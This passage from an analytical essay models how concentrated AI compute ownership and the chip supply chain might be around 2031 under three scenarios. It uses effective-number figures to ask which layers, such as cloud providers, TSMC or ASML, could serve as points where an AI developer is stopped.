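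Growth well short of this would still change suppliers' leverage. If two developers used 40% of the world's compute, one that lost its cloud providers would have to replace about a fifth of the world's supply. A cloud provider's refusal or a halt in chip deliveries would therefore harm a developer more, but the cloud provider would also lose a much larger part of its business by refusing.

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations come to $900.9 billion, but EconoTimes reports that only $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030. Even with these long contracts, suppliers, prices and the companies themselves could all change before Anthropic spends the rest.

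### Three possible futures

The effective number provides a way to compare these futures at each layer. The shares below are illustrative assumptions for around 2031, except where they follow from the forecasts.

If present trends continue, data-centre ownership would stay as concentrated as it was at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic would quadruple their compute every year for five years, while the other three leading developers would triple theirs. In-house chips would cut Nvidia's share of new compute to 50%, with Google at 25% and five other designers at 5% each. TSMC would keep 85% of leading-edge manufacturing, Samsung and Intel would split the rest, and the three memory makers would become equal in size.

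With many new owners, production looks the same, but the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute falls from 71% to 50%. Twenty-five neoclouds, developers and national projects have 2% each. If the hyperscalers keep their relative sizes, the effective number of owners is:

1 / (0.061 + 25 × 0.02²) ≈ 14

No developer pulls ahead in this case, so their effective number stays at 4.5.

In a scenario with a second supply chain, Chinese companies take a quarter of the market at every layer. One Chinese company supplies each stage of production, and five with equal shares own data centres and develop models. The rest of the market follows present trends.

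| Layer | Recent figure | Present trends | Many new owners | Second supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Data-centre owners | 7.9 | 7.9 | 14 | 12 |
| Chip designers | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Leading-edge manufacturers | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory makers | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| EUV machine makers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Data-centre owners outnumber developers in every column. If present trends continue, chip designers and memory makers also lose their advantage, mainly because two developers come to dominate the frontier. Persuading OpenAI and Anthropic directly would then be simpler than going through Nvidia, Google and other suppliers. Only manufacturing and EUV lithography remain clearly more concentrated than development, and a refusal takes longest to have an effect at those layers.

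New data-centre owners make it harder to organise a refusal by cloud providers, but they do not change the role of TSMC and ASML. They also bring in more governments. The US government might need help from the UAE or France to switch off chips already installed in Abu Dhabi or near Paris, though it could still block the next delivery by itself.

A second supply chain would weaken suppliers as a correction point more than is apparent from its figures. An effective number of 1.6 for EUV means that two companies would have to refuse, one under Dutch authority and one under Chinese. A developer in a third country could go to whichever was willing. An American developer would have more trouble, because its own government could forbid it to buy Chinese chips. This case is also the furthest off, since Chinese EUV machines are forecast to reach commercial scale in the late 2030s. Until then, the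 outcome will probably fall between the first two cases, depending largely on how many neoclouds can pay their debts and how many governments finish the projects they have announced.

By 2031 even a small owner could have 3.7 gigawatts of compute (one per cent of 370 gigawatts), nearly twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The leading developers would be far ahead by then, but a national project of that size could train a model at least as capable as the best of 2025. Once the chips were installed, only the owner, the operator or the host government could stop the project quickly.
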